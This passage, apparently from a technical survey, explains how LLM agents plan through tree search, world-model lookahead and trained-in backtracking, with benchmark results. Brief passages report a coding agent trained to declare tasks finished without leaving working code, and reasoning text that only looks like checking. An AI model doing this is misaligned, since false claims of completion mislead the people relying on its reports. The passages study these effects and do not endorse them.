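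GPT-4o scores each state because the search has no oracle to check whether the agent has succeeded. It uses the screenshots along the path to rate the attempt as successful (1), failed (0) or on the way to success (0.5), and the program averages 20 of these ratings.

With GPT-4o as the agent, search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. The final sequence could contain at most five actions. On VisualWebArena, the agent with search still did better than an agent without search that could take 30 actions, which succeeded in 19.8% of tasks.

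Koh and colleagues also compared their search with a form of best-of-k on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, using the same evaluator to choose among complete attempts. Best-of-k levelled off at 30% success after about seven attempts. A search using roughly as much compute as five attempts reached 32%, and a larger search reached 37%. The search's advantage at similar compute is small, but unlike best-of-k, it kept improving as it used more compute.

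Code is easier to search because a program can save and restore files. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) stored each state of a software project in a tree resembling the history kept by Git, a version-control system. It used a modified UCT formula that rewarded exploring near the root and penalized going very deep. Its evaluator also wrote an explanation with each score, and the agent received that explanation when it tried again from the parent state.

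On 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench, the search raised the scores of all five models by 4.0 to 6.7 percentage points. GPT-4o's score rose from 25.7% to 31.0%. Antoniades and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 23%, but they divided each gain by the score with search. Dividing by the score without search, as is usual, gives about 30%.

In one case, the agent edited the code, ran tests that passed, and declared the task finished. The evaluator gave this state a low score and pointed out cases that the tests might have missed. The agent then tried again from an earlier state, wrote new tests, which failed, and fixed the problem.

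### Why the search depends on its evaluator

A tree search uses its evaluator at every level to choose between unfinished attempts, while best-of-k uses it only once, to compare a few finished ones. If an evaluator picks the right branch 80% of the time, it makes five correct choices in a row only about 33% of the time. At 90%, this rises to about 59%. Backtracking can correct some of the mistakes, but only if a later score reveals them.

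*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measures how accurate an evaluator has to be. The researchers had a 13-billion-parameter model write database queries and solve school math problems by writing programs, and they compared tree search with repeated correction and re-ranking (best-of-k). In the first experiments, they created evaluators of known accuracy by taking each program's true score and inverting it at random in a chosen share of cases.

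Tree search did worse than both simpler methods when the evaluator was right 80% of the time or less, and began to overtake them only at about 90%. This threshold comes from one older model and short programs, so it may differ for other agents, but it shows that an evaluator can be good enough for best-of-k and still too weak for tree search.

Chen and colleagues then used realistic evaluators. The strongest one for database queries used information about whether a query ran and what it returned, and it ranked a correct query above a wrong one 85% to 89% of the time. With this evaluator, tree search produced correct queries in 67.5% of cases on one test and 21.7% on another, while re-ranking reached 70.3% and 23.7%. On the second test, tree search took 266 seconds per question, compared with 16 for re-ranking.

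In at least half the cases where re-ranking found the right answer and tree search missed it, tree search failed because the evaluator scored a wrong program higher than a correct one. In the remaining cases, the search ended before it found a correct program.

Even a perfect evaluator may give no useful guidance early on. In the experiment with true scores, tree search missed 25 database queries that repeated correction got right. In 12 of them, several partial queries had the same score and tree search failed to choose the right one. Often they all scored 0 because no branch had yet led to a correct result. LATS had the same difficulty on HotpotQA when Zhou and colleagues removed the model's own scores.

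Averaging several judgments can improve an evaluator considerably. In the 200-task experiment by Koh and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 24.5% of tasks without search, 28.5% with a single GPT-4o verdict per state, and 37.0% with the average of 20 verdicts. Using the true result instead of GPT-4o's verdicts raised the success rate to 43.5%. In *SWE-Search*, when the search had found a correct solution, selecting by average trajectory value picked it 73% of the time. A debate between several model instances raised this to 84%.

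In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. Search often helps a lot in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, but little in open-ended writing. With a poor evaluator, more search can even lower accuracy. Suppose the evaluator has a 5% chance of mistaking each wrong candidate for a correct one. The chance that it makes at least one such mistake is 40% with 10 wrong candidates and 92% with 50.

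### Returning to an earlier state

How a program returns to an earlier state depends on what the agent has changed. Searching Wikipedia changes nothing, so in HotpotQA the program only has to restore the earlier text of the context. In ALFWorld, it must also put back any objects the agent has moved, such as a mug taken from a desk. Zhou and colleagues describe the two main limitations of LATS as the computation it requires and the need to revert the environment, though they point out that many test environments allow reverting.

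LATS can buy a product in WebShop and then reset because the purchases are simulated. In a real shop, a search with the 30 trajectories used in the experiment could place up to 30 orders before it finished.

A browser's back button often fails to restore an earlier state fully, because it can lose text the agent has typed or its position on the page. Koh and colleagues therefore reset the website and repeated every action leading to the desired state. This takes longer for deeper states, and on a live website the page may have changed in the meantime. According to *Clearing the Fog* (2026), some databases and simulated laboratories offer no simple way to go back. Its system instead changes which branch of the history the model sees, but this doesn't undo changes the model has already made to a database.

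Web agents need a way to handle actions they can't undo. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes safe actions, such as scrolling or opening a link, from destructive ones that change data on the server. Before each action, simple rules flag buttons that might be destructive, and the search leaves these until later. After the action, the program checks what kind of request the browser sent. If the request probably changed data, the program discards all earlier states and makes the current one the new root.

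To return to an earlier page, their program opens a second browser tab and repeats the necessary steps there. It shortens the replay by starting from the nearest page it can open directly by URL. At each step it compares the page with the one it saw before, and if they differ, it gives up and leaves the original tab unchanged.

These precautions are far from complete. Only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance were destructive, so the search postponed many harmless ones. The later check is more reliable, but it happens after the agent has acted. Discarding the old states keeps the search from relying on a situation that no longer exists, but it doesn't undo the action itself, such as placing an order.

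Dihan and colleagues added their components one at a time on 155 WebArena tasks with GPT-4o:

| Version | Success, % | Actions generated per task |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent | 47.7 | 9.3 |
| With only feasible actions offered and invalid ones rejected | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| With several varied proposals per step, duplicates merged | 54.8 | 25.3 |
| With basic tree search | 51.6 | 24.8 |
| With destructive-action handling and direct page addresses | 51.6 | 27.1 |
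| With a better rule for choosing actions | 58.7 | 29.7 |
| With checked backtracking | 60.0 | 31.3 |

Almost half of the total gain came from rejecting invalid actions, before any search was added. With basic tree search added, the system solved five fewer tasks. The full system solved eight more tasks than the best version without search, mainly because of its rule for choosing actions, which favours safe actions early and accepts a final answer only when it looks convincing.

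The program can save the entire state of a computer that the developer controls. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves and restores a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, within milliseconds, and does the saving while the agent waits for the model's next output. *Planarian* (2026) extends this to changes in remote services, even those that have no function for saving their state. These systems remove a practical limit on search. As *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) explains, an agent that has to relaunch its tools to return to an earlier state must either explore fewer alternatives or accept long delays.

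But reliable restoration doesn't make a search effective. *Returning to Development States* (2026) gave coding agents full snapshots of their machines on 25 of the harder tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Plain retries solved 17 tasks, and the search over snapshots solved 6. The search divided its budget among too many branches and often chose intermediate states that only looked promising. Each new agent also had to work out what the previous one had been doing. The set is small, but the results clearly favour starting again.

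### What the search costs

In the LATS experiments, a successful search on a HotpotQA question used about 173,000 tokens on average. Koh and colleagues estimate that their search may need up to 20 times as many model calls as an agent without it. The full system in *WebOperator* generated more than three times as many actions as the ReAct agent.

Papers are difficult to compare because they report different quantities. Wei and colleagues recommend separately reporting the computation used to propose steps, to score them and to check results, along with the total time. Counting only the agent's proposals can understate a method's computation, since the evaluator may use most of it.

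### Variety, recovery and lookahead in a tree

Tree search makes the model propose several actions from the same state, which an act-observe loop never does, but those actions may not differ much. Antoniades and colleagues found that when their agent returned to a state and had no feedback, it often took nearly the same action again. The evaluator's explanations were important for getting it to try something else.

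The UCT formula also counts visits separately for each piece of text, so it can treat a reworded idea as a new one (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*). In the worked example, a branch with 6 visits had a bonus of 0.62. If those visits had been split evenly between two wordings of the same idea, each would have had a bonus of 0.88, and the search would keep returning to an idea it had already explored. Zhang and colleagues let related branches share their counts, which improved results on five mathematics and seven search benchmarks. The self-consistency score in LATS also discourages variety, because it favours the actions that the model proposes most often.

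Some newer systems let the model choose the branch. In *TreeSeeker* (2026), the model reads a summary of the tree and decides in words whether to continue, explore or go back. In *TreeFlex*, by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), the model is trained to choose which state to resume.

For recovery, the main advantage of tree search over Reflexion is that the agent can keep the part of an attempt that went well. In *WebOperator*, about 40% of the successful tasks involved at least one return to an earlier state. A plain loop might also have completed some of these, since an agent can sometimes find its own way back. Search recovers by undoing errors, so once an action has changed something permanently, the agent has to continue from the damaged state, as it would in a loop.

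Lookahead is the biggest difference between this design and a loop, because the results of later actions can change which earlier action the agent finally takes. Koh and colleagues varied the maximum depth of their search on the same 200 tasks. The success rate was 24.5% without search, 32.0% when the search looked one action ahead, 35.0% with two and 37.0% with five. Looking one action ahead therefore produced more than half of the gain. All the searches had the same limit of 20 states, so a deeper search had fewer states for alternatives at each level.

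A tree search would probably pass the lookahead test with the mug. If the experimenter moved the lamp to desk 2, the branch through desk 1 would fail and the one through desk 2 would succeed, so the program would choose a different first action. But it could make this choice only after the agent had tried both desks. To choose correctly before acting, the agent would need a world model that predicts the result of each action.

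## Predicting consequences before acting

Suppose a shopping agent has found the right shirt, but the wrong size is selected and the agent could click "buy" next. With the tree searches described so far, the agent would have to make the purchase to see the result, then reset the shop. An agent with a world model predicts the result before acting.

In the usual cycle, the agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts the state each would lead to, an evaluator scores the predicted states, and the program carries out the action with the best score. The agent then observes the real result and the cycle starts again. Control engineers call this model predictive control.

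The other designs described so far do not require the model to work out what each available action would do and compare the results before acting. A written plan or a thought may still mention a consequence, such as that a purchase is final.

A prediction can't supply facts that the agent has never observed. At the start of the mug task, a world model can predict that a desk may well have a lamp on it, but not that desk 1 has one and desk 2 doesn't. Once the agent has seen both desks, the world model can predict what the agent could do if it went back to either one.

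### RAP: a search through imagined states

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses one language model as both agent and world model. Its method, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), prompts the model once for possible actions and again to predict the state that would follow. RAP runs a Monte Carlo tree search like the one in LATS, but entirely on predicted states.

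One test was Blocksworld, where the solver must rearrange up to five blocks into given stacks. The program keeps a list of facts about which block is on which. For each move, the model predicts which facts change, and the program updates the list and works out which moves are now legal. A move scores well if the model assigns it a high probability and the predicted state meets more of the goal's conditions.

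In one problem, the goal included putting the orange block on the red one, but doing this first made another part of the goal impossible. An ordinary chain of reasoning started with that move and failed. RAP did the same in its first rounds of search, then found an order that worked.

Blocksworld problems solved, in per cent, by the minimum number of moves required:

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
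|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one chain of reasoning | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| LLaMA-33B, at least one of ten plans correct | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4, one chain of reasoning | 50 | 63 | 40 |
| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 10 rounds of search | 100 | 86 | 26 |
| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 20 rounds of search | 100 | 88 | 42 |

Generating ten plans and checking them with a perfect judge solved almost no problems, so repeated attempts alone don't explain RAP's success. The program's list of legal moves probably explains some of it, since the other methods had to work out which moves were possible.

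RAP solved far fewer of the longer problems. With the larger Llama-2 70B, 10 rounds of search and solved examples of mixed lengths, it solved 74% of six-move problems, 48% of eight-move problems, 17% of ten-move problems and 9% of twelve-move problems. Longer plans allow more chances for prediction errors, but they also have many more possible sequences to search. Doubling the rounds raised LLaMA-33B's score on six-move problems from 26% to 42%, so the limited number of rounds accounts for part of the decline.

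### WebDreamer: imagining the result of a click

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to websites in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, since submitting an order or creating an account may be impossible to undo. In their system, WebDreamer, GPT-4o proposes actions, removes those that look irrelevant, and briefly describes how each remaining action would change the page. It then rates these imagined outcomes on the same scale from 0 to 1 that Koh and colleagues used in their tree search, and the program averages over several outcomes and ratings.

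In one example, the agent could click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box. "Electronics" had the highest score, 0.8, so the program clicked it and started the cycle again on the real page.

Success rates, in per cent:

| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop without lookahead | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Tree search with real actions | 26.2 | – | – |
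| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as world model | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B as world model | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B as world model | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

The last two benchmarks use live websites, which a tree search can't reset. The samples are small, with 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web and 104 from Mind2Web-Live. On Mind2Web-Live, WebDreamer's lead over the loop is five tasks.

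On VisualWebArena, tree search succeeded slightly more often than WebDreamer but took far longer. On shopping tasks, tree search averaged 11.4 actions and 786 seconds, while WebDreamer averaged 4.5 actions and 179 seconds. The reactive loop also averaged 4.5 actions but took only 88 seconds.

Gu and colleagues also removed the predictions and had GPT-4o rate the proposed actions directly. This was only slightly better than the loop and much worse than WebDreamer, so the predictions added a benefit beyond having several actions to choose from. The quality of the world model also mattered. The small Qwen2-VL-7B did not help on two of the three benchmarks until the researchers trained it on 3.1 million website interactions to produce Dreamer-7B.

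### Compounding errors and extra model calls

Prediction errors compound over several steps, like an evaluator's errors in a tree search. With independent errors and an accuracy of p per step, a predictor is right about all of the next n steps with probability

pⁿ

If errors are independent, a predictor that is 90% accurate at each step has a 59% chance of getting five steps in a row right and a 35% chance of getting ten. To get all ten right 90% of the time, it would need to be about 99% accurate at each step.

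This calculation can be too pessimistic, because many errors don't affect the decision. The program also discards its old predictions after each real action, so an error about the fifth step matters only if it changes the choice of the first step. The calculation can also be too optimistic. Once the world model predicts a false state, it bases its next predictions on that state, which makes further errors more likely.

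Lookahead also requires more model calls. The one-step planner in *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes K + 2 calls per action, where K is the number of candidate actions. One call proposes the candidates, K calls predict their results and one selects the best. With five candidates, that makes seven calls per action, so a ten-action task needs 70 calls, compared with 10 for a loop that makes one call per action.

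Planning further ahead requires many more model calls. Suppose the planner follows each of the five candidates for three steps instead of one. For each candidate, every additional step needs one call to choose an imagined action and another to predict its result, which brings the total to 27 calls per real action. A full tree with five actions at every state would need 155 predictions. The program can make predictions for different candidates at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

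### Imagine-then-Plan: choosing how far to look

An agent can make fewer calls by looking ahead only when a decision seems to need it. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the agent choose how many steps to look ahead before every action, from zero up to a maximum of five in ALFWorld and seven in WebShop. At zero, the agent behaves like an ordinary loop. Otherwise, it writes the next action, the world model predicts the observation, and the two repeat this until they reach the chosen depth.

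The agent imagines one future, whereas WebDreamer compares several. The agent then checks that future for conflicts or lack of progress and chooses its real action, which may differ from the first action it imagined.

The main world model was Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on trajectories from the test environments. In one version of the system, the agent itself had no extra training. In the other, the researchers trained the agent to choose both its actions and its depth, partly by reinforcement learning with the reward

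r = r_env − 0.2K − 0.01

where r_env is the reward from the environment and K is now the number of imagined steps. The last term is a small charge for each real action.

Success on 140 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3-8B as the agent, in per cent:

| Method | Untrained agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 19.3 | – |
| RAP | 28.6 | – |
| Imitation of expert trajectories | – | 70.7 |
| Choice among several candidates, no world model, similar compute | 36.4 | 78.1 |
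| Imagine-then-Plan | 41.4 | 88.6 |

With the world model, the untrained agent scored 22 percentage points higher than ReAct, but only 5 points higher than an agent that used similar compute to choose among candidates. Part of that 5-point gain may come from knowledge of the game rather than foresight, because the world model had learned from ALFWorld trajectories and the other agent lacked that knowledge.

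The results by task type also suggest limited foresight, because the untrained Imagine-then-Plan agent gained least over ReAct on tasks that required an intermediate step. It solved 31 more tasks than ReAct overall, but 27 of these only required putting one or two objects somewhere. On the 81 tasks that involved cleaning, heating, cooling or using a lamp, it solved 16 and ReAct solved 12. On the 13 lamp tasks like the one with the mug, it solved 3 and ReAct solved 1.

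The trained agent solved 10 of the 13 lamp tasks, but an agent trained only to imitate experts solved 9. Without the reinforcement-learning stage, the trained agent's overall score fell from 88.6% to 71.4%, about the same as with imitation alone. Either the predictions helped only once the agent had learned when to use them, or much of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself.

A world model's knowledge of the environment seems to matter more than its size. The untrained agent did worse with DeepSeek-V3.2 as its world model than with the small fine-tuned models, though DeepSeek-V3.2 is much larger. It had no training on ALFWorld. The trained system took a median of 14.2 seconds to choose each action, and usually spent more than half of that time predicting what would happen.

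### Predictions that lead to the right decision

A prediction can look accurate and still mislead the agent. If it reproduces a page of search results but omits the one suitable product, nearly all the text is correct, yet the agent will click on something else. Huang and colleagues tested this by deleting items from real observations and scoring the results by word overlap, where 1 is a perfect match. Observations missing the item needed for the next action scored 0.96, higher than the 0.80 for those missing irrelevant content, even though the first deletion was the harmful one.

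They proposed a reward based on the agent's next decision:

R = −|ℓ(a | predicted state) − ℓ(a | real state)|

Here a is the next action in a recorded trajectory, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token that a fixed reference model gives to that action. The reward is highest, at zero, when the predicted and real states make the action equally likely. A prediction loses reward even if it makes the right action more likely than the real state does, for example by leaving out a complication. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward was 0.10 for deleting the needed item and 0.76 for deleting irrelevant content.

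Training a WebShop world model with this reward raised its rate of exact next-page predictions only from 79.1% to 79.2%, but its predictions led to better decisions. In one test, Qwen3-8B worked through tasks inside the world model, and its actions were then replayed in WebShop. Of the 29 tasks Qwen3-8B could solve when acting in WebShop directly, the replayed actions solved 10 with the original world model and 14 with the retrained one. For GPT-5, the share of directly solvable tasks that the replayed actions also solved rose only from 73% to 74%.

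For one-step planning with five candidates, lookahead helped, but retraining the world model added little. On 200 WebShop tasks, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 14.5% without lookahead to 24.0% with the original world model and 25.5% with the retrained one. GPT-4o's rose from 19.0% to 26.0% and 26.5%. Retraining thus added three successful tasks for Qwen3-8B and one for GPT-4o, which could be chance. The planner was not tested choosing among the five candidates without predictions, so the gain from lookahead may not come entirely from foresight.

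When GPT-4o used lookahead with the retrained world model, it solved 31 tasks that it had failed without lookahead, but failed 16 that it had solved without it.

World models can also overestimate how well an agent will do. The very small Qwen3-0.6B solved none of 200 text adventure games, but inside the original world model it appeared to solve 42.5% of them. Retraining the world model reduced this to 9.5%. Such overestimates are especially dangerous before an irreversible action, because the agent discovers the error only when it can no longer undo the action.

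### World models written as programs

If an environment has fixed rules, a language model can write them down once as a program, which then predicts the consequences of actions. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng et al., 2026) did this for four Atari games. The language model received selected moments from recorded play and a description of the objects, controls and layout, then wrote a Python simulation of each game.

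A second language model, the planner, then chose actions using previews of what would happen if it held each control for 8 frames, or 16 in the game *Skiing*. Each preview covers one decision, so this setup doesn't test planning over several.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, with Qwen3-Coder as the planner, the program correctly predicted the player's exact final position for 48.7% of the chosen actions. The figure was 0.3% for PoE-World, an earlier method that combines many small programs, and 2% for a language model predicting the result directly. Yet the planner reached five of the game's eight subgoals with each of the three methods. It also reached five when the previews came from the real game, so better predictions could not have helped this planner.

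Other planners gave different results. Claude 4 Sonnet reached all eight subgoals with real previews but only five with any of the predicted ones, which suggests that inaccurate predictions limited its performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached all eight even with a language model's previews, which were almost never exactly right.

Across the four games and five planners, Dong and colleagues compared 56 pairs of prediction methods that differed in accuracy. The more accurate method led to a better result in 16 pairs, the same result in 28 and a worse result in 12. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the 12 worse results may be due to chance, but accuracy predicted success only weakly.

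A program also makes prediction errors of its own. These simulations always give the same result for the same action, so they can't represent enemies that move at random. A small error in the player's position after one frame can grow large by the eighth.

### How deep useful lookahead goes

A survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, lists 16 methods that use world models while an agent works. Five look one step ahead, eight look several steps ahead, two simulate whole trajectories and one chooses without simulating any steps. The list includes LATS, although it takes real actions. A method's maximum depth doesn't show whether its later steps improve the result. Testing that requires running the same agent at different depths.

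| Study | Setting | Effect of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | GPT-4o on live websites | Best at one step, with smaller gains at two and three |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld | Success peaks at three steps, then falls |
| R-WoM, as described by Li and colleagues | Computer tasks, with tutorials retrieved for the world model | Useful up to three steps, then worse |

On live websites, much of the problem came from the imagined actions. Gu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to propose helpful-looking actions that were not available on the page it had just predicted. Every imagined future then looked promising, so the scores no longer separated good first actions from bad ones. Koh and colleagues' tree search, which took real actions on copies of websites, kept improving as it looked further ahead, up to five steps. This contrast suggests that deeper lookahead helps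 on websites when the agent can rely on the results it sees.

Prediction is easier in small, regular environments. Li and colleagues report fine-tuned world models that predict a single step in ALFWorld with about 99% accuracy. By the formula above, such a model would predict five steps in a row correctly 95% of the time. At the 79% accuracy measured in WebShop, it would do so 31% of the time, although accuracy was measured by exact matching, which also counts harmless errors.

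Long simulations of WebShop go wrong in practice. When Huang and colleagues ran four Qwen agents inside world models, the agents reached the 50-step limit in 82% to 97% of runs because the world models failed to reproduce the completion of a purchase. In WebShop itself, the same agents finished in 8 to 17 steps on average and never reached the limit.

When a language model serves as the world model, lookahead therefore seems useful for about one step on open websites, and about three in simpler environments or with good instructions. These limits may be out of date for the strongest current models, since the first two measurements in the table used GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter model. When the rules are known, using a program as the world model can support deeper searches. Li and colleagues describe a system that translates game rules into Python and runs a tree search on the code. It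 matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in most of the games tested.

### Stopping before an irreversible step

Predicting one step ahead is often enough to prevent an irreversible mistake, since the agent may only need to predict that clicking a button will place an order. But the program must also be able to reject every candidate action. WebDreamer always takes the highest-scoring action, even if all the scores are low.

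Li and colleagues describe systems that use a world model to check actions the agent has proposed. The simplest carries out an action only if the world model predicts success. Another, WAC, sends low-confidence actions back to the agent with the reasons and asks for new actions. On VisualWebArena, this worked better than always choosing the best of the original candidates.

Harm is harder to prevent when it appears several steps later or where the agent can't observe it. The survey reports that language models often miss hidden knock-on effects in company computer systems. It also cites evidence that some agents consult an available world model in fewer than 1% of episodes. A program could require a prediction before every purchase or deletion instead of relying on the agent to ask for one.

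### Variety, recovery and lookahead in imagination

An agent with a world model can consider several routes without changing anything in the environment. This gives it more ways to reach a goal only if the routes it proposes really differ and its predictions don't rule out good ones. None of these experiments blocked a route and counted how many others the agent tried.

The design helps with recovery mainly by preventing some errors. After a real error, WebDreamer can choose again from the page it sees, much as a loop would, while RAP produces a finished plan and cannot respond to new observations. Predictions could also help an agent notice errors that produce no message, because an unexpected result suggests that something went wrong. WorldMind, another system in the survey by Li and colleagues, compares its predictions with what happens and turns the failures into rules, such as having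 to hold a knife before slicing.

Once the agent in the mug task has seen both desks, it could use a world model to predict, before taking a step, that desk 1 leads to success. It could then pass the lookahead test without trying both routes first, which an agent that searches through real actions can't do. Reaching the lit lamp takes three actions from the middle of the room, about as far ahead as the measured predictions have been useful. A planner that predicts only one step would depend on its evaluator to recognise that a mug beside a lamp is better than a mug alone.

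## Planning and self-correction trained into the model

WebDreamer relies on a program that requests a prediction before every action. Training can instead lead a model to predict, backtrack and check its work in the text it writes between actions. The program around the model can then be a simple loop of actions and observations, even if the agent does some of what used to require Reflexion or a search tree.

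### What the training rewards

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, often at length, before it answers or acts. Developers train it largely by reinforcement learning, with a reward that often depends only on the result, such as whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests.

One common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts. An attempt with reward R receives the advantage

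A = (R − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that task. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the successful ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then makes every token of the successful attempts more likely and every token of the failed ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

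Training can teach a model to backtrack by rewarding only successful attempts. In the Game of 24, an attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13 might begin with 4 × 9 = 36, from which 24 can't be reached. The model can still succeed if it writes that it should go back and try 13 − 9. Over many problems, rewarding these successes makes the model more likely to go back after a dead end. But every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, so training can also reinforce remarks that only look like checking.

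Developers can also train a model on examples of search. In the *TreeFlex* paper, Li and colleagues describe four systems trained on searches written out as text, including ASTRO, which learns from Monte Carlo tree searches converted into reasoning text. In all four, the model returns to an earlier state by writing it out again. That is enough in the Game of 24, where a state is a few numbers, but it doesn't undo an agent's actions in its environment, such as taking the mug from desk 1.

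### Forecasts written before acting

In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to write a short forecast before it acts. The forecast gives a percentage chance of success and summarises what will probably happen if the model follows its current plan.

The training had three stages. First, the model learned from a large collection of recorded agent runs. At random points in these runs, the researchers had inserted a summary of what happened later, with another model's estimate of the chance of success. The model had to produce this text from the earlier steps alone. It then learned to write such forecasts in a fixed format. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded good forecasts as well as good results. The reward for a stated probability q was

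R = I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. A forecast of 80% earns 0.96 after a success and −0.64 after a failure. The expected reward is highest when q equals the true chance of success, so overconfidence costs the model something.

Training also rewarded the model when keywords from its forecast appeared later in the run. A keyword match is weaker evidence of foresight, because an agent can make a forecast come true by following it. If it forecasts a search for a singer's earlier band and then runs that search, the keywords match even if it predicted nothing about the results.

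The tests were seven sets of search questions (including HotpotQA) and problems from three years of AIME, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning was the last stage of training for all the models in the table.

| Earlier training | Search questions, average % | AIME, average % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs, no forecasts | 46.1 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary runs, then forecast format | 47.0 | 28.0 |
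| Runs with summaries, no forecasts | 45.2 | 27.8 |
| Runs with summaries, then forecast format | 49.1 | 28.4 |
| The same, with rewards for good forecasts | 50.6 | 29.5 |

The format helped much more when the model had first trained on the summaries. Without that training, the format slightly lowered the search score before reinforcement learning, from 38.2% to 37.4%. Zhang and colleagues call this the "format-capability gap", meaning that a model can learn to write plausible forecasts without learning to predict. Training on the summaries alone didn't help, so writing the forecast seems to account for part of the improvement.

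The gains are modest, especially in mathematics. An earlier method of training on predictions reached 48.4% on the search questions and 28.6% on AIME. The comparisons are also between ways of training one small model, so they don't show how its forecasts would compare with those of a separate world model.

The gap limits what an observer can learn from reasoning text. Like the stock phrases in *ReFlect*, a paragraph about consequences may have no effect on the next action. Editing the forecast and checking whether the next action changes would be more informative than reading it.

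### TreeFlex: choosing which state to resume

TreeFlex lets the model direct a tree search but leaves saving and restoring states to the program. The same model acts as both navigator and worker. As navigator, it reads a short summary of every saved state, chooses one to resume without using a formula such as UCT, and writes an instruction. The program restores that state, and the model, now as worker, carries out the instruction without seeing the other branches. The worker saves a new state or proposes a solution, and the navigator either accepts the proposal or continues from any saved state.

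The training reward was 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, with deductions for invalid tool calls and, in research tasks, for straying from the instruction. Li and colleagues gave no reward for branching or going back.

An evaluation of TreeFlex tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which requires an agent to combine evidence from several documents. It compared TreeFlex with a ReAct loop and FoldAgent, which hands subtasks to temporary branches and keeps only a report from each. All three had a context limit of about 32,000 tokens.

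| Design | Accuracy before training, % | Accuracy after training, % | Searches and document reads per attempt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | 36.2 | 41.5 | 5.4 |
| FoldAgent | 33.1 | 42.8 | 12.8 |
| TreeFlex | 43.6 | 48.8 | 30.4 |

TreeFlex led the loop by 7.4 percentage points before training and by 7.3 after. Its advantage therefore seems to come from its design and prompts, since learning to navigate the tree added no more than ordinary training added to the loop.

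TreeFlex also made over five times as many searches and reads, but this doesn't explain its whole lead. Choosing an answer by vote from five of the loop's attempts took 27.0 searches and reads and reached 44.0% accuracy. Giving the loop a 254,000-token context raised its accuracy only to 42.7%. The gains came mostly from harder questions. On 67 questions that a separate loop agent had failed all eight times, TreeFlex scored 13.4% and the trained loop scored 3.9%.

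With a 9-billion-parameter model, training raised TreeFlex's score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.1% to 54.9% and FoldAgent's from 31.7% to 43.3%. FoldAgent scored low before training because it opened a branch in only 2 of 1,500 runs, and 96% of its runs ended at the context limit. Prompting it to work in small branches raised its score to 49.5% without any training.

Training this improved FoldAgent then lowered its score to 45.2%, probably because the training reward didn't match the final test. During training, the agent earned a reward only if it declared the task finished, while the final test graded whatever code it left behind. The agent learned to declare tasks finished more often, but fewer runs left working code without that declaration.

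Training also made TreeFlex backtrack less on coding tasks. The share of runs that returned to an earlier state fell from 43.0% to 12.2%, even as more tasks succeeded, so rewarding results doesn't necessarily produce more visible search.

### Planning without a planning step

A developer can also train a model on another agent's plans. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran Qwen3-Coder-30B inside Claude Code. It solved 42.8% of SWE-bench Verified without a planning step and 48.2% when prompted to plan first. They then fine-tuned it on 576 successful runs in which a stronger model had planned and then acted. The fine-tuned model solved 52.8% without a planning step, more than the original model solved with one.

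Planning may be only part of what the model learned, because the planning stage of those runs could include a lot of exploring the code. But the result shows that training can help a model at least as much as the program's planning step did.

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding and removing a planning component in the program that runs the model. The component asked the model for a plan and put the latest version into the context at every step. This raised the small Nemotron-3 30B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 13.6% to 25.2%. Without the plan, 68.6% of the model's runs ended before it had edited any file.

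For Nemotron-3 550B, the largest model tested, the planning component lowered the success rate from 67.8% to 65.8%, which could be chance, and cut costs by about 30%. The savings came largely from checking less after an edit, and some of that checking may have been useful. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), runs in which the agent tested its code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success for all three models studied. This correlation held after the researchers controlled for agent design, programming language and run length.

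### Strong models in minimal loops

If strong models plan and check their own work, a minimal loop should work almost as well for them as an elaborate program. Several recent comparisons use the 100-line mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is the command line. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for reading and editing files, use much longer instructions, and automatically shorten the history.

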